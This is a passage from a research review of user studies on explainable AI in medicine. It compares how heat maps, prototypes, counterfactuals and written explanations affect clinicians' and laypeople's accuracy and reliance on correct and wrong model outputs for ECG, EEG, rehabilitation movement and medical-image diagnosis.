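The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw maps of one correctness level. They made 20 predictions with feedback on what the classifier had decided, then 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

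| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a loss of ten percentage points in accuracy, or two extra errors in 20 trials, would matter. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at both higher levels. It fell by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55%, and the data ruled out a further loss of ten.

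The researchers see this as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the map make no difference. A simpler explanation, a steady decline that stops at chance, fits the results about as well. The first two drops were 6.6 and 8.1 points, which left the 70% group only 4.4 points above chance, with almost no room to fall further.

The averages also obscure large differences between participants. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, a score that guessing would produce less than 1% of the time, while many of the others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful maps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the classifier, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

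### Naming the rule and feeling that one understands

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI had used. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heat maps named the peaks and valleys. Among the 23 high scorers in that group, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the nine may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, since an abstract curve is hard to describe. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the curve beneath them, and for them the format itself may have been the obstacle.

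Participants also rated the explanations. In the group with fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of the group with 55% overlap, whose predictions were hardly better than guesses. Ratings tracked performance only when the maps were fully correct, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 across the five questions. At the other levels, most correlations were close to zero. Even with fully correct maps, the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy among participants who scored below 80%. A manufacturer that surveys users about its heat maps therefore learns little about whether they understand the model, unless it already knows that the maps are right.

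### What the experiment isolates

The groups differed only in where the highlighted stretch lay, so the error in the maps must have caused the fall in accuracy. This design supports a stronger causal claim than those of the other studies in this section. But the experiment did not involve clinicians, a real model or decisions about patients.

The simulated classifier was also never wrong, so there were no errors to catch, and a correct map was accurate about both the classifier and the curve. In a false alert for atrial fibrillation (AF), a map can be accurate about the classifier but not about the signal, because it shows what misled the model. There was also no group without heat maps, so the near-chance results at 70% and 55% could mean either that the maps drew attention to the wrong place or that they were useless.

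The percentages do not transfer to real heat maps either. Developers usually report deletion scores rather than overlap with a known region, and the errors of real attribution methods may look nothing like a sideways shift. The shape of the hidden feature may also matter. If the peaks were symmetrical, the tip was still well inside the highlighted stretch at 85% overlap but almost at its edge at 55%. A cardiologist who knows where a P wave belongs might handle a shift that these participants could not.

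### Pictures in place of waveforms

An older experiment tested prototypes instead of heat maps, and its participants included ten clinicians. The neural network in *PIP* (Ghods and Cook, 2022) compares a recording with learned prototypes and turns each prototype into a small picture, such as a figure climbing stairs. Users can supply the sketches that the network learns to draw, although in this study the researchers drew them. When a prototype lies between two classes, the picture can blend two sketches.

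The 35 participants (19 from science and engineering, ten clinicians and six others) had to work out the model's output from three kinds of display. The data came from motion sensors, car diagnostics and spoken Arabic digits.

| Display | Accuracy, all participants | Accuracy, clinicians | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes as pictures | 90% | 90% | 12 seconds |
| Decision tree | 79% | 83% | 58 seconds |
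| Prototypes as waveforms | 35% | 33% | 36 seconds |

Participants predicted the model's output much better from pictures than from waveforms, but this is weak evidence of how well they understood the model. Both displays showed a similarity score above each prototype. With pictures, participants could find the highest score and name the activity in the drawing. With waveforms, they also had to work out which class the wave belonged to, apparently without a label, and nobody managed this for the spoken digits. A caption naming the class might have worked as well as the drawing.

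The drawing is just as clear when the model is wrong. If the network mistakes level walking for climbing stairs, the user sees a figure on a staircase but not the part of the signal that caused the mistake. The decision tree was slower to use, but it shows the steps that lead to the output. Ten of the 11 people who found the tree the most interpretable came from science and engineering, and some valued being able to fix the model. Participants also reported slightly more trust in the tree than in the pictures, although they made more errors with it.

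The clinicians said they wouldn't spend time on a raw trace or a decision tree in an emergency. But on a scale from interpretability (0) to accuracy (100), they placed themselves at 82 on average. This preference for accuracy counts against PIP, which misclassified 10.2% of the motion recordings, compared with 4.4% for a standard black-box network.

### More information, no better predictions

In *XAI for Time Series Classification*, a University of Bergen study, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues tested whether people predict a model's answers better when they get more than prototypes. The 65 participants were students and researchers in informatics. They all saw six prototypes, three per class. One group saw only these, a second also saw a counterfactual for each prototype, and a third saw the counterfactuals and could also change points on the curve to see how the model's answer changed.

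Each curve covered 24 hours. The model classified household power demand as winter or summer, and pedestrian counts in Melbourne's Chinatown and electric-car charging as weekday or weekend. In the test, participants predicted the model's class for ten new curves per dataset. They had no explanations of these curves and could not go back to the examples, so the test measured what they had learned about the model in general.

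| Group | Household power | Chinatown | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Prototypes, counterfactuals and model inspection | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

Overall accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The group with the least information did best, but the paper reports no significance test. With 16 to 24 people per group on each dataset and large differences between individuals, a gap of six points could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the extra material had no visible benefit.

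Håvardstun and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a rule of thumb learned from prototypes may work on most curves, while someone who experiments with the model finds the exceptions and abandons the rule. Second, all three groups spent about 16 minutes on the task, so those with more to study gave less time to each part.

The models differed in accuracy, which makes the results harder to interpret. The power and Chinatown models were right 98% and 96% of the time, so anyone who recognised a typical weekend could predict the Chinatown model without knowing how it worked. The charging model was right only 57% of the time, whereas always answering "weekday" would be right on five days in seven, or 71%. Participants may have done worst on this dataset because the model had no sensible rule for them to find.

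In *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, the Bergen group and its Spanish partners (Marti-Perez, Håvardstun et al., 2025) later simplified the curves themselves, replacing each with a few straight segments. Across 28 datasets, their best method kept an average of 22% of the time points and left the classifier's answer unchanged in 95% of cases. They then tested the simplified prototypes on a language model, GPT-4.1, but not on people. The model predicted the classifier best when the curves were moderately detailed. Such simulators are a doubtful substitute for people because they "can bypass explanations", according to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*.

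Which examples people see may matter as much as how many. *INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) presents software that picks a small set of important and varied stretches of a signal to show how a forecasting model behaves. In an experiment, 103 participants studied six examples of a model that predicted share prices, then tried to recognise its predictions among three options. They were right 77% of the time with the new selection and 68% with an older method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

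Three intensive-care clinicians saw similar summaries for a heart-rate model. One noticed that the model relied on the three most recent readings, which matched how it was built. However, the clinicians called the model good and trustworthy whichever summary they saw, even when the examples were random. They also wanted a heat map or something similar for individual predictions, since examples of general behaviour did not explain those.

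### Why the scores don't rank the formats

Accuracy was similar with fully correct heat maps (69.0%) and the Bergen prototypes (70.2%), although participants with heat maps had an explanation of every test curve, while the Bergen participants had to rely on memory. Participants reached 90% with PIP, but they could almost read the answer off its display.

| Study | What participants had during the test | Options per question |
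|---|---|---|
| Baer and colleagues | The curve and its heat map | 2 |
| Ghods and Cook | Similarity scores with prototypes, or a decision tree | 2, 6 or 10 |
| Håvardstun and colleagues | The curve alone | 2 |
| Eini Porat and colleagues | A price curve and three sets of predictions | 3 |

The signals also differed in difficulty. Baer and colleagues deliberately hid the decisive feature, whereas the Bergen curves followed familiar daily routines. A fair comparison would randomly assign participants to see heat maps, prototypes or no explanation for the same model and recordings, which none of the four studies did.

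*Rules or Weights?* (2026) shows how to include part of that comparison. Over ten trials, its participants predicted a model's output from a list of attributes, first without an explanation and then with one. The gain from the first answer to the second can be attributed to the explanation more clearly than a score of 69% or 70% can, although answering the same question twice may itself improve accuracy.

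### From predicting the model to judging its output

Even a clear gain in forward simulation may not carry over to real decisions. *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable ai* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found in online experiments that results on artificial tasks, such as predicting the AI's decision, did not predict results when people made actual decisions with its help. People's ratings also did not predict how well they performed.

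Predicting a model's output and noticing that the output is wrong are different tasks. A doctor who has learned that a model reacts to uneven heartbeats will correctly predict the false AF alert described earlier for the patient with premature beats. She scores a point for forward simulation whether or not she notices that the alert is wrong.

Baer and colleagues accept that forward simulation doesn't measure decisions, but treat it as a minimum requirement. They argue that if an explanation can't help people predict a simple classifier under controlled conditions, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This argument is reasonable for heat maps, whose purpose is to show what the model used, but less convincing for explanations that make an answer easier to check, in Fok and Weld's sense. For example, the display that marks where P waves should be could be useful to a cardiologist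 and still fail a forward-simulation test.

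## Experiments with clinicians reading EEG, ECG and movement data

When clinicians read real recordings with a model's help, researchers can measure whether they reach the right diagnosis, which forward simulation does not measure. To measure what the explanation contributes, researchers need to compare readers who see only the model's output with readers who also see its explanation. Comparing assisted readers with unaided ones measures the combined effect of the output and the explanation.

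Several experiments on body signals did not test readers with the model's output alone, so their results can't rule out that the explanation added nothing or did harm. Suppose readers get 50% of cases right on their own and 70% with both an output and an explanation. The explanation added nothing if they would also have reached 70% with the output alone, and it lowered their accuracy if they would have reached 75%.

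### A large gain in reading EEGs

ProtoPMed-EEG, the model described earlier that compares an EEG with stored examples, produced one of the largest gains in accuracy. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested it with eight medical professionals in the journal version of their paper, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*. The group included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from fields such as neurology and dermatology, but no EEG specialists.

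After some basic training, each reader classified the same 100 EEG samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the system and once without. The researchers randomly chose who would use the system first. The system showed the EEG, one similar stored example and a bar chart of the predicted classes.

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 47% | 71% |
| Average time per sample | 25 seconds | 32 seconds |
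| Agreement between pairs of readers | 47% | 62% |

All eight readers improved. The true gain may be larger than 24 points because readers who used the system first may have learned from it, which would have raised their unaided scores two weeks later. All seven readers who answered a survey afterwards believed they had become better at identifying the patterns after using the system.

However, no reader saw the predictions without the stored example, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation caused the gain. A reader who ignored the example and always chose the highest bar would have scored as well as the model. The main article does not give the model's accuracy on these 100 samples, so it is unclear whether the readers did better or worse than they would have by copying its predictions.

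Barnett and colleagues also write that the explanations help users judge how far to trust a particular prediction. Testing that would require reporting how often readers rejected wrong predictions, but the main article gives only overall accuracy. There may have been few wrong predictions to reject, because the researchers chose samples on which experts largely agreed, and these are probably easier for the model too. A nurse in intensive care would also see many EEGs on which experts disagree, and the study doesn't show how much the system would help her with them.

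### Diagnoses before and after an explanation

Researchers can also separate the effects of advice and explanation by showing them one after the other and recording the reader's diagnosis each time. Cabitza and colleagues (2023), in *Painting the Black Box White*, did this with 25 residents and 19 specialists in cardiology at a hospital in Siena. They invited each reader to diagnose 20 ECGs online with advice from a simulated AI. Of the 44 readers, 21 gave one diagnosis before any advice, a second after seeing the AI's diagnosis and a third after reading the explanation. The other 23 saw the advice from the start, so they never recorded an unaided diagnosis.

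The researchers told the readers that the AI had generated the explanations, but a cardiologist had written them. One explanation gave missing P waves and irregular beats as the reasons for diagnosing atrial fibrillation. Because there was no model, the experiment cannot test faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches the model's computation. It shows how cardiologists respond to reasons that read like a colleague's note. Text from a real system might contain different errors.

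The AI's diagnosis was right in 70% of the 20 cases, and eight of the explanations were wrong or not fully relevant. The researchers put five cases with correct diagnoses and explanations first, to avoid making readers suspicious early on. The remaining 15 cases contained all six wrong diagnoses and all eight faulty explanations. This order may have made readers more willing to accept the later errors.

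Readers rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was, where "appropriate" meant both relevant and correct. They rated faulty explanations about the same as correct ones. This weakens the argument that users can check an explanation against their own knowledge, because these readers had the ECG in front of them and were trained to interpret it. Some of the faults may have been subtle, though, since some of the faulty explanations were only partly irrelevant.

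After readers had a chance to respond to the AI's advice, the researchers showed them an explanation and counted how often they changed their diagnosis. Readers changed it more often when the AI's diagnosis was right than when it was wrong, with an effect size of 0.52 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). Whether the explanation was correct made hardly any difference by itself (0.07). Only the combination of a correct diagnosis and a correct explanation led to significantly more changes than the other combinations.

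Cabitza and colleagues conclude that good explanations can make a system more persuasive, especially when its diagnosis is right. But nobody in the experiment got a second look at the ECG without an explanation, so some readers may have changed their minds only because they had more time to think or were asked again in the survey.

The correlations across readers also don't show that explanations persuade people mainly for the better. Readers who rated the explanations more highly changed more often from a wrong diagnosis to a right one (correlation 0.52), but also from a right one to a wrong one (0.39). Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but with 44 readers, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Experience could explain part of the first correlation, because residents rated the explanations more highly than specialists did and probably had more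 wrong diagnoses to correct.

Trust in AI rose significantly during the experiment among the less experienced readers but not among the experts. Final trust correlated strongly with the ratings of the explanations (0.71). Readers rated faulty explanations about as highly as correct ones, so the increase in trust does not show that they had checked the explanations and found them sound.

The paper doesn't report the two figures that would be most useful: the accuracy of the diagnoses at each stage, and the share of wrong advice that readers rejected before and after the explanation. The researchers have published their data, so others may be able to calculate both.

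### Marking the trace or naming the diagnosis

*Tell Me or Show Me* (Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues, 2025) compared showing physicians where to look on an ECG, as a heat map does, with giving them the conclusion, as an alert does. In this small exploratory study, 23 physicians at a German university hospital each diagnosed nine ECGs: three plain, three with the relevant segments marked in colour, and three with a written diagnosis. An anaesthetist graded the answers without knowing which kind of help the physician had received, and gave half a point for partly correct answers.

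| | Plain ECG | Marked segments | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of viewing time on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Feeling of autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |

The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between the plain ECG and the written diagnosis. Each physician read just three ECGs of each kind, so one answer could change their score by 33 points. The study could therefore have missed a real benefit of the markings.

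The markings changed where the physicians looked, but those who spent more time looking at the relevant segments were not more accurate, whichever kind of help they had. A physician can look at the right part of an ECG and still not recognise what is wrong. This matters for heat maps because the markings in this study were always in the right place, and no attribution method can guarantee that. Many participants found the markings distracting and hard to ignore, and some had trouble following their usual routine for reading an ECG. Fourteen of the 23 participants preferred the written diagnosis.

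The written diagnosis in this experiment stands in for a model's output and was given without reasons. The study therefore has the output-only condition that the EEG study lacks, but no condition that combines the diagnosis with the markings. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest trying that combination next.

Both kinds of help were always correct, so the physicians had no errors to catch, but they could still reject correct help. They earned only 80% of the points even with the correct diagnosis on the screen. The researchers had described the algorithm as very good but not perfect, and they suspect that some physicians rejected the diagnosis because they couldn't find the evidence for it in the trace. If so, markings might work better beside a diagnosis than they did alone, because they would show physicians where to check it. Fok and Weld's theory of verification predicts this kind of benefit.

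### Therapists and wrong movement scores

Experiments on stroke rehabilitation provide more information about wrong outputs. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, recruited seven therapists, averaging about 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with none. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged how close the hand came to the target and whether the patient compensated with other movements, such as leaning to the side. A neural network assessed the same exercises from joint positions recorded by a depth camera.

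The experiment compared two kinds of explanation. The first was a chart that showed the three features with the highest SHAP scores and compared the patient's affected side with the unaffected one. The second added a counterfactual text to the same chart. One text stated how much smaller two shoulder and elbow measurements would have to be for the score to drop from 2 (full range of motion) to 0.

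All 17 participants used both versions, in random order, with eight cases in each. They scored each case before and after seeing the network's output. The researchers selected the cases so that five of the eight outputs were wrong. The table shows how the participants' F1-scores changed on those cases, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change after seeing a wrong output | SHAP features | SHAP features and counterfactuals |
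|---|---|---|
| Therapists | −8.6 | −2.8 |
| Laypeople | −18.0 | −14.0 |

Both therapists and laypeople did worse when shown a wrong model output than when working alone, but their performance dropped less when they also saw counterfactuals. Expertise seems to have protected the therapists to some extent, since their performance dropped less without counterfactuals than the laypeople's did with them.

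Across right and wrong outputs combined, most scores were also lower with the AI than without it. The only exception was a marginal improvement among the therapists. Lower scores are to be expected when most of the advice is wrong, and they don't show that the network would make therapists worse in ordinary use. In cross-validation, its F1-score was 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation.

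The study also had no condition in which participants saw the network's score without an explanation, so it can't show whether either explanation was better than none. The SHAP chart may have made the wrong scores more convincing, or participants may have followed those scores just as often without it. Participants also spent longer on each case with counterfactuals, an average of 75 seconds compared with 57, which may account for some of the benefit.

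### What the 21% reduction counts

Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21%, or 29 of 136 decisions. But the 136 covers all decisions in each condition (17 people with eight cases each), including those about correct outputs. The 29 is the net gain in correct decisions, after subtracting the correct outputs that participants newly rejected.

| Counterfactuals compared with SHAP features alone | Therapists | Laypeople | All |
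|---|---|---|---|
| Additional wrong outputs rejected | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 | 39 of 85 |
| Additional right outputs rejected | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 | 10 of 51 |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 | 29 of 136 |

The improvement is much larger than 21% when measured as a share of the wrong outputs. The error detection rate rose by about 46 percentage points overall (39 of 85), but the rate at which participants rejected correct outputs also rose, by about 20 points.

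The therapists' results are the least encouraging. Their rejection rate rose by about 31 percentage points for wrong outputs and 29 for right ones, which in signal detection terms looks like a change in bias rather than better discrimination. The counterfactuals seem to have made the therapists more sceptical of the network in general, which helped because most of its outputs were wrong. The laypeople did become more selective. Their rejection rate rose by 56 points for wrong outputs and 13 for right ones.

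The results would be less favorable with a more realistic share of errors. Suppose the network were right about 80 of 100 exercises and both groups' rejection rates rose by the same amounts as in the experiment. The therapists would catch about six more errors but reject about 23 more correct scores. The laypeople would catch about 11 more errors and reject about 11 more correct scores, leaving them no better off. These rates may not carry over to a more accurate network, since people may become less suspicious when they see fewer errors. But the experiment doesn't support adding counterfactuals to a system that is usually right.

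The counts are also hard to reconcile with the F1-scores. With counterfactuals, laypeople rejected 28 more of the 50 wrong outputs, yet their F1-score on those cases fell only four points less. One likely reason is that the scoring scale has three levels, so if the correct score is 0 and the network gives 2, a participant who changes it to 1 has rejected the wrong output but still given a wrong score.

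Participants' trust ratings are consistent with a general loss of confidence. They rated their trust at about 74 out of 100 for the system with SHAP features and 45 for the system with added counterfactuals. Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the network's real accuracy on these cases, 37.5%, and suggest that counterfactuals may help people estimate a model's accuracy. But a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy. Participants also found the counterfactual version more frustrating and more work to use, and one therapist thought it could be more confusing. Any of these could lower trust in a good model too.

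### When agreement is not accuracy

An earlier experiment on the same kind of exercises included the missing comparison. In *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment*, Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2021) had seven therapists each assess 15 videos with each of three systems. The first showed only the video, the second added the model's predicted scores, and the third also added an analysis of the most important movement features.

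The main result is that therapists agreed with each other more when they used the full system (average F1-score of 0.71) than when they had only the video (0.66). This comparison again does not separate the effect of the predicted scores from that of the analysis.

Agreement is also a risky substitute for accuracy, because therapists who all follow the same wrong score agree perfectly. Something like this happened in Lee and Chew's later experiment. After participants saw wrong outputs with SHAP features, agreement rose by 1.4 points among therapists and 8.0 among laypeople, while their accuracy fell. When wrong outputs came with counterfactuals, agreement fell. The same doubt applies to the increase in agreement among the EEG readers, although accuracy also rose in that study.

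The 2021 study also let therapists use explanations to correct the system. The system's final score was a weighted average of the scores from the neural network and from a set of rules based on therapists' knowledge. Therapists could look at the features behind a score and tell the software to include or remove one. They could also set a threshold for a particular patient, such as how high the hand has to reach. After this feedback, the system's F1-score for matching a therapist's assessment rose from 0.84 to 0.91.

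A therapist who corrects a rule may prevent the same error the next time the patient does the exercise, while rejecting a score affects only that score. However, the screen also showed therapists how much a proposed change would improve the system's performance, such as a 17% gain from including the highest position the hand reached. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the therapists' knowledge and how much from the software's hints.

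### Learning about the model from examples

Explanations might also be more useful for learning a model's strengths and weaknesses than for judging a single output. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 16 therapists in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*. In one condition, the therapists saw the network's score and a chart of SHAP features. In the other, they could also explore similar recordings from the training data and see, for each one, how well the network had performed on that patient and how much therapists had agreed. Four of the eight outputs in each condition were wrong.

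| F1-score | SHAP features: alone | SHAP features: with AI | Examples added: alone | Examples added: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 84 | 88 | 87 | 88 |
| Wrong outputs | 79 | 68 | 86 | 79 |
| All cases | 81 | 78 | 86 | 84 |

When the network's output was wrong, therapists' scores fell by 11 points if they saw only the features and by seven if they also saw the examples. The researchers interpret the smaller fall as better-calibrated reliance. But on the same cases, therapists' unaided scores already differed by seven points between the two conditions, more than the difference between the two falls. The cases in one condition may have been easier, or therapists may have learned something from the examples about scoring the exercise rather than about the network.

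Therapists rejected wrong outputs in 44.4% of all decisions with features alone and in 45.1% with examples added, according to the paper's table. Since half the outputs were wrong, therapists caught about 89% and 90% of the errors, a difference of roughly one decision in the whole experiment.

A detection rate near 90% is also less impressive than it sounds, because it can include errors that therapists rejected without help from the explanation. For example, a therapist may give a score of 1 before seeing the network's wrong score of 2, and then keep her own. Her score may also be wrong, which would explain how the therapists could reject nearly all the errors and still have an F1-score of only 68. A better measure would count only the cases in which the reader first agreed with the wrong output, or would have, and then noticed the mistake.

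The examples did seem to save time. Therapists averaged 45 seconds per assessment after exploring them, compared with 60 seconds in the other condition. But some participants were confused about how the interactive display worked.

### How the designs compare

The studies differ in what they compared, and in how many wrong outputs the readers had a chance to catch.

| Study | Readers | What readers saw in each condition | Share of wrong outputs | Error detection rate |
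|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | 8 medical professionals | EEG alone; EEG with predictions and a stored example | Not given in the main article | Not given in the main article |
| Cabitza and colleagues | 44 cardiology readers | ECG alone (21 readers only); then a diagnosis; then an explanation | 30% | Not reported |
| Grundgeiger and colleagues | 23 physicians | ECG alone; marked segments; written diagnosis | 0% | Not measurable |
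| Lee and colleagues (2021) | 7 therapists | Video alone; predicted scores; predicted scores with feature analysis | Not set by the design | Not among the study's measures |
| Lee and Chew | 7 therapists and 10 laypeople | Video alone; then an output with SHAP features, or with features and counterfactuals | 62.5% | About 46 points higher with counterfactuals |
| Lee and colleagues (2024) | 16 therapists | Video alone; then an output with SHAP features, with or without examples from the training data | 50% | About 89% with features, 90% with examples added |

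Only the 2021 study tested its readers under all three conditions (no AI, the output alone, and the output with an explanation), but it measured agreement rather than accuracy. The ECG study in Siena came close to this design by showing the diagnosis first and then the explanation. It lacked a comparison group that looked at the ECG a second time without an explanation.

The three movement studies are also less independent than they appear, because each used recordings of 15 stroke survivors, apparently the same people. Each study also judged participants or models against a therapist's assessments, so a participant who disagreed with that therapist for good reasons would count as wrong. Replications with other patients, and with several therapists setting the reference score, would provide stronger evidence than another experiment on the same videos.

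When most outputs in a study are wrong, researchers can measure error detection with only a few cases, but readers who distrust everything will score well. A realistic share of wrong outputs requires many more cases per reader. With eight cases and an error rate of 10%, more than 40% of readers would never see a wrong output. With 100 samples per reader, as in the EEG study, each reader would see about ten. That study's eight readers would have had about 80 chances to catch an error in each condition, close to the 85 in Lee and Chew's experiment, without the model seeming worse than it is.

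## Larger experiments with medical images and what they imply for sensors

The reader experiments on ECGs, EEGs and movement recordings had between 7 and 44 participants, and most had no condition in which people saw the model's output without an explanation. Experiments with X-rays, scans and skin photographs often have that condition, and some have hundreds of participants. They can show what an explanation adds to a prediction, although their participants look at pictures rather than signals.

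### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a systematic fault. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each received descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

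Clinicians' baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. Six other cases included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps on the X-ray. The table gives the change in accuracy from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

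| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat maps reduced the clinicians' loss of accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a benefit of 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the heat maps were useless. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

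The heat maps should have given clinicians a good chance of noticing the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians know that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour comments that a clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating. Colour over a rib doesn't show that the model is estimating the patient's age, and a clinician may take it for a badly placed mark on the lung behind the rib.

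### Written explanations

Written explanations spare the reader this guesswork, but they can also be more convincing than they should be. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. The participants were trained to read chest X-rays but did not specialise in it. For each X-ray, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

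Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Clinical correctness differs from faithfulness because an explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 points less accurate than those with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map alone. The clearest harm compared with no explanation came when the suggestion was wrong but the text was largely correct, as it might be if it accurately described a shadow on the lung that isn't pneumonia. In these cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model.

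The combination of text and heat map worked best when right suggestions had good explanations and wrong ones had poor explanations. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. But a doctor can't tell in advance whether an explanation will help in this way, and over the whole set the gains and losses cancelled out. The balance might be better in ordinary use, because wrong suggestions normally come with poorer explanations, whereas Kayser and colleagues selected cases to cover all levels of explanation quality evenly.

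Participants' preferences did not match these results. They ranked text alone first and heat maps last. They also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced both sets of suggestions.

Lay people are even easier to persuade. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 members of the public judge whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, ten with a correct AI prediction and two with a wrong one. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the predictions with either the model's confidence, a heat map, similar images or text from a language model. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, once people had the AI's help.

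| Display | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more with right predictions also hurt more with wrong ones. They seem to have made people more willing to accept advice rather than better at judging it. Text had the best average because five out of six predictions were right. On these figures, its advantage over the prediction alone would disappear if about 42% of predictions were wrong.

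Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction without an explanation helped them most, adding about 26 percentage points. *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (HospiMedica, 2026), which covers the published version, also reports that clinicians did best without an explanation. The physicians resisted wrong predictions better than the lay participants did, perhaps partly because they had few right diagnoses to lose. In both groups, wrong predictions did more harm when people saw them before forming their own opinion.

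Written reasoning did better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). The 101 US radiologists in the study each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. Those who received GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who received its standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

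Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the language model's errors. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, and 16 of the 20 were right, compared with 15 in the standard output. Radiologists who just copied the diagnosis would have gained five of the 7.2 points. The standard output averaged 63 words and sometimes included a short rationale, so it was not entirely free of explanation.

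### Differences between individual readers

Averages can hide readers who respond in opposite ways. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They judged 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The model compares parts of the image with stored examples, much as ProtoPMed-EEG compares whole EEGs.

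The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, then to 14.3 when the explanation was added. About 85% of the total improvement came with the estimate. The further drop with the explanation was not statistically significant. A paired comparison of the ten individual changes, which suits this design better than the paper's test, was not significant either. Because the explanation always came last, practice could also account for some of the improvement seen with it.

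Six participants did better with the explanations and four did worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days less error to 4.6 days more. One person's agreement with the model doubled from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The second person wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and their error rose by 4.4 days. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so ignoring it was usually a mistake.

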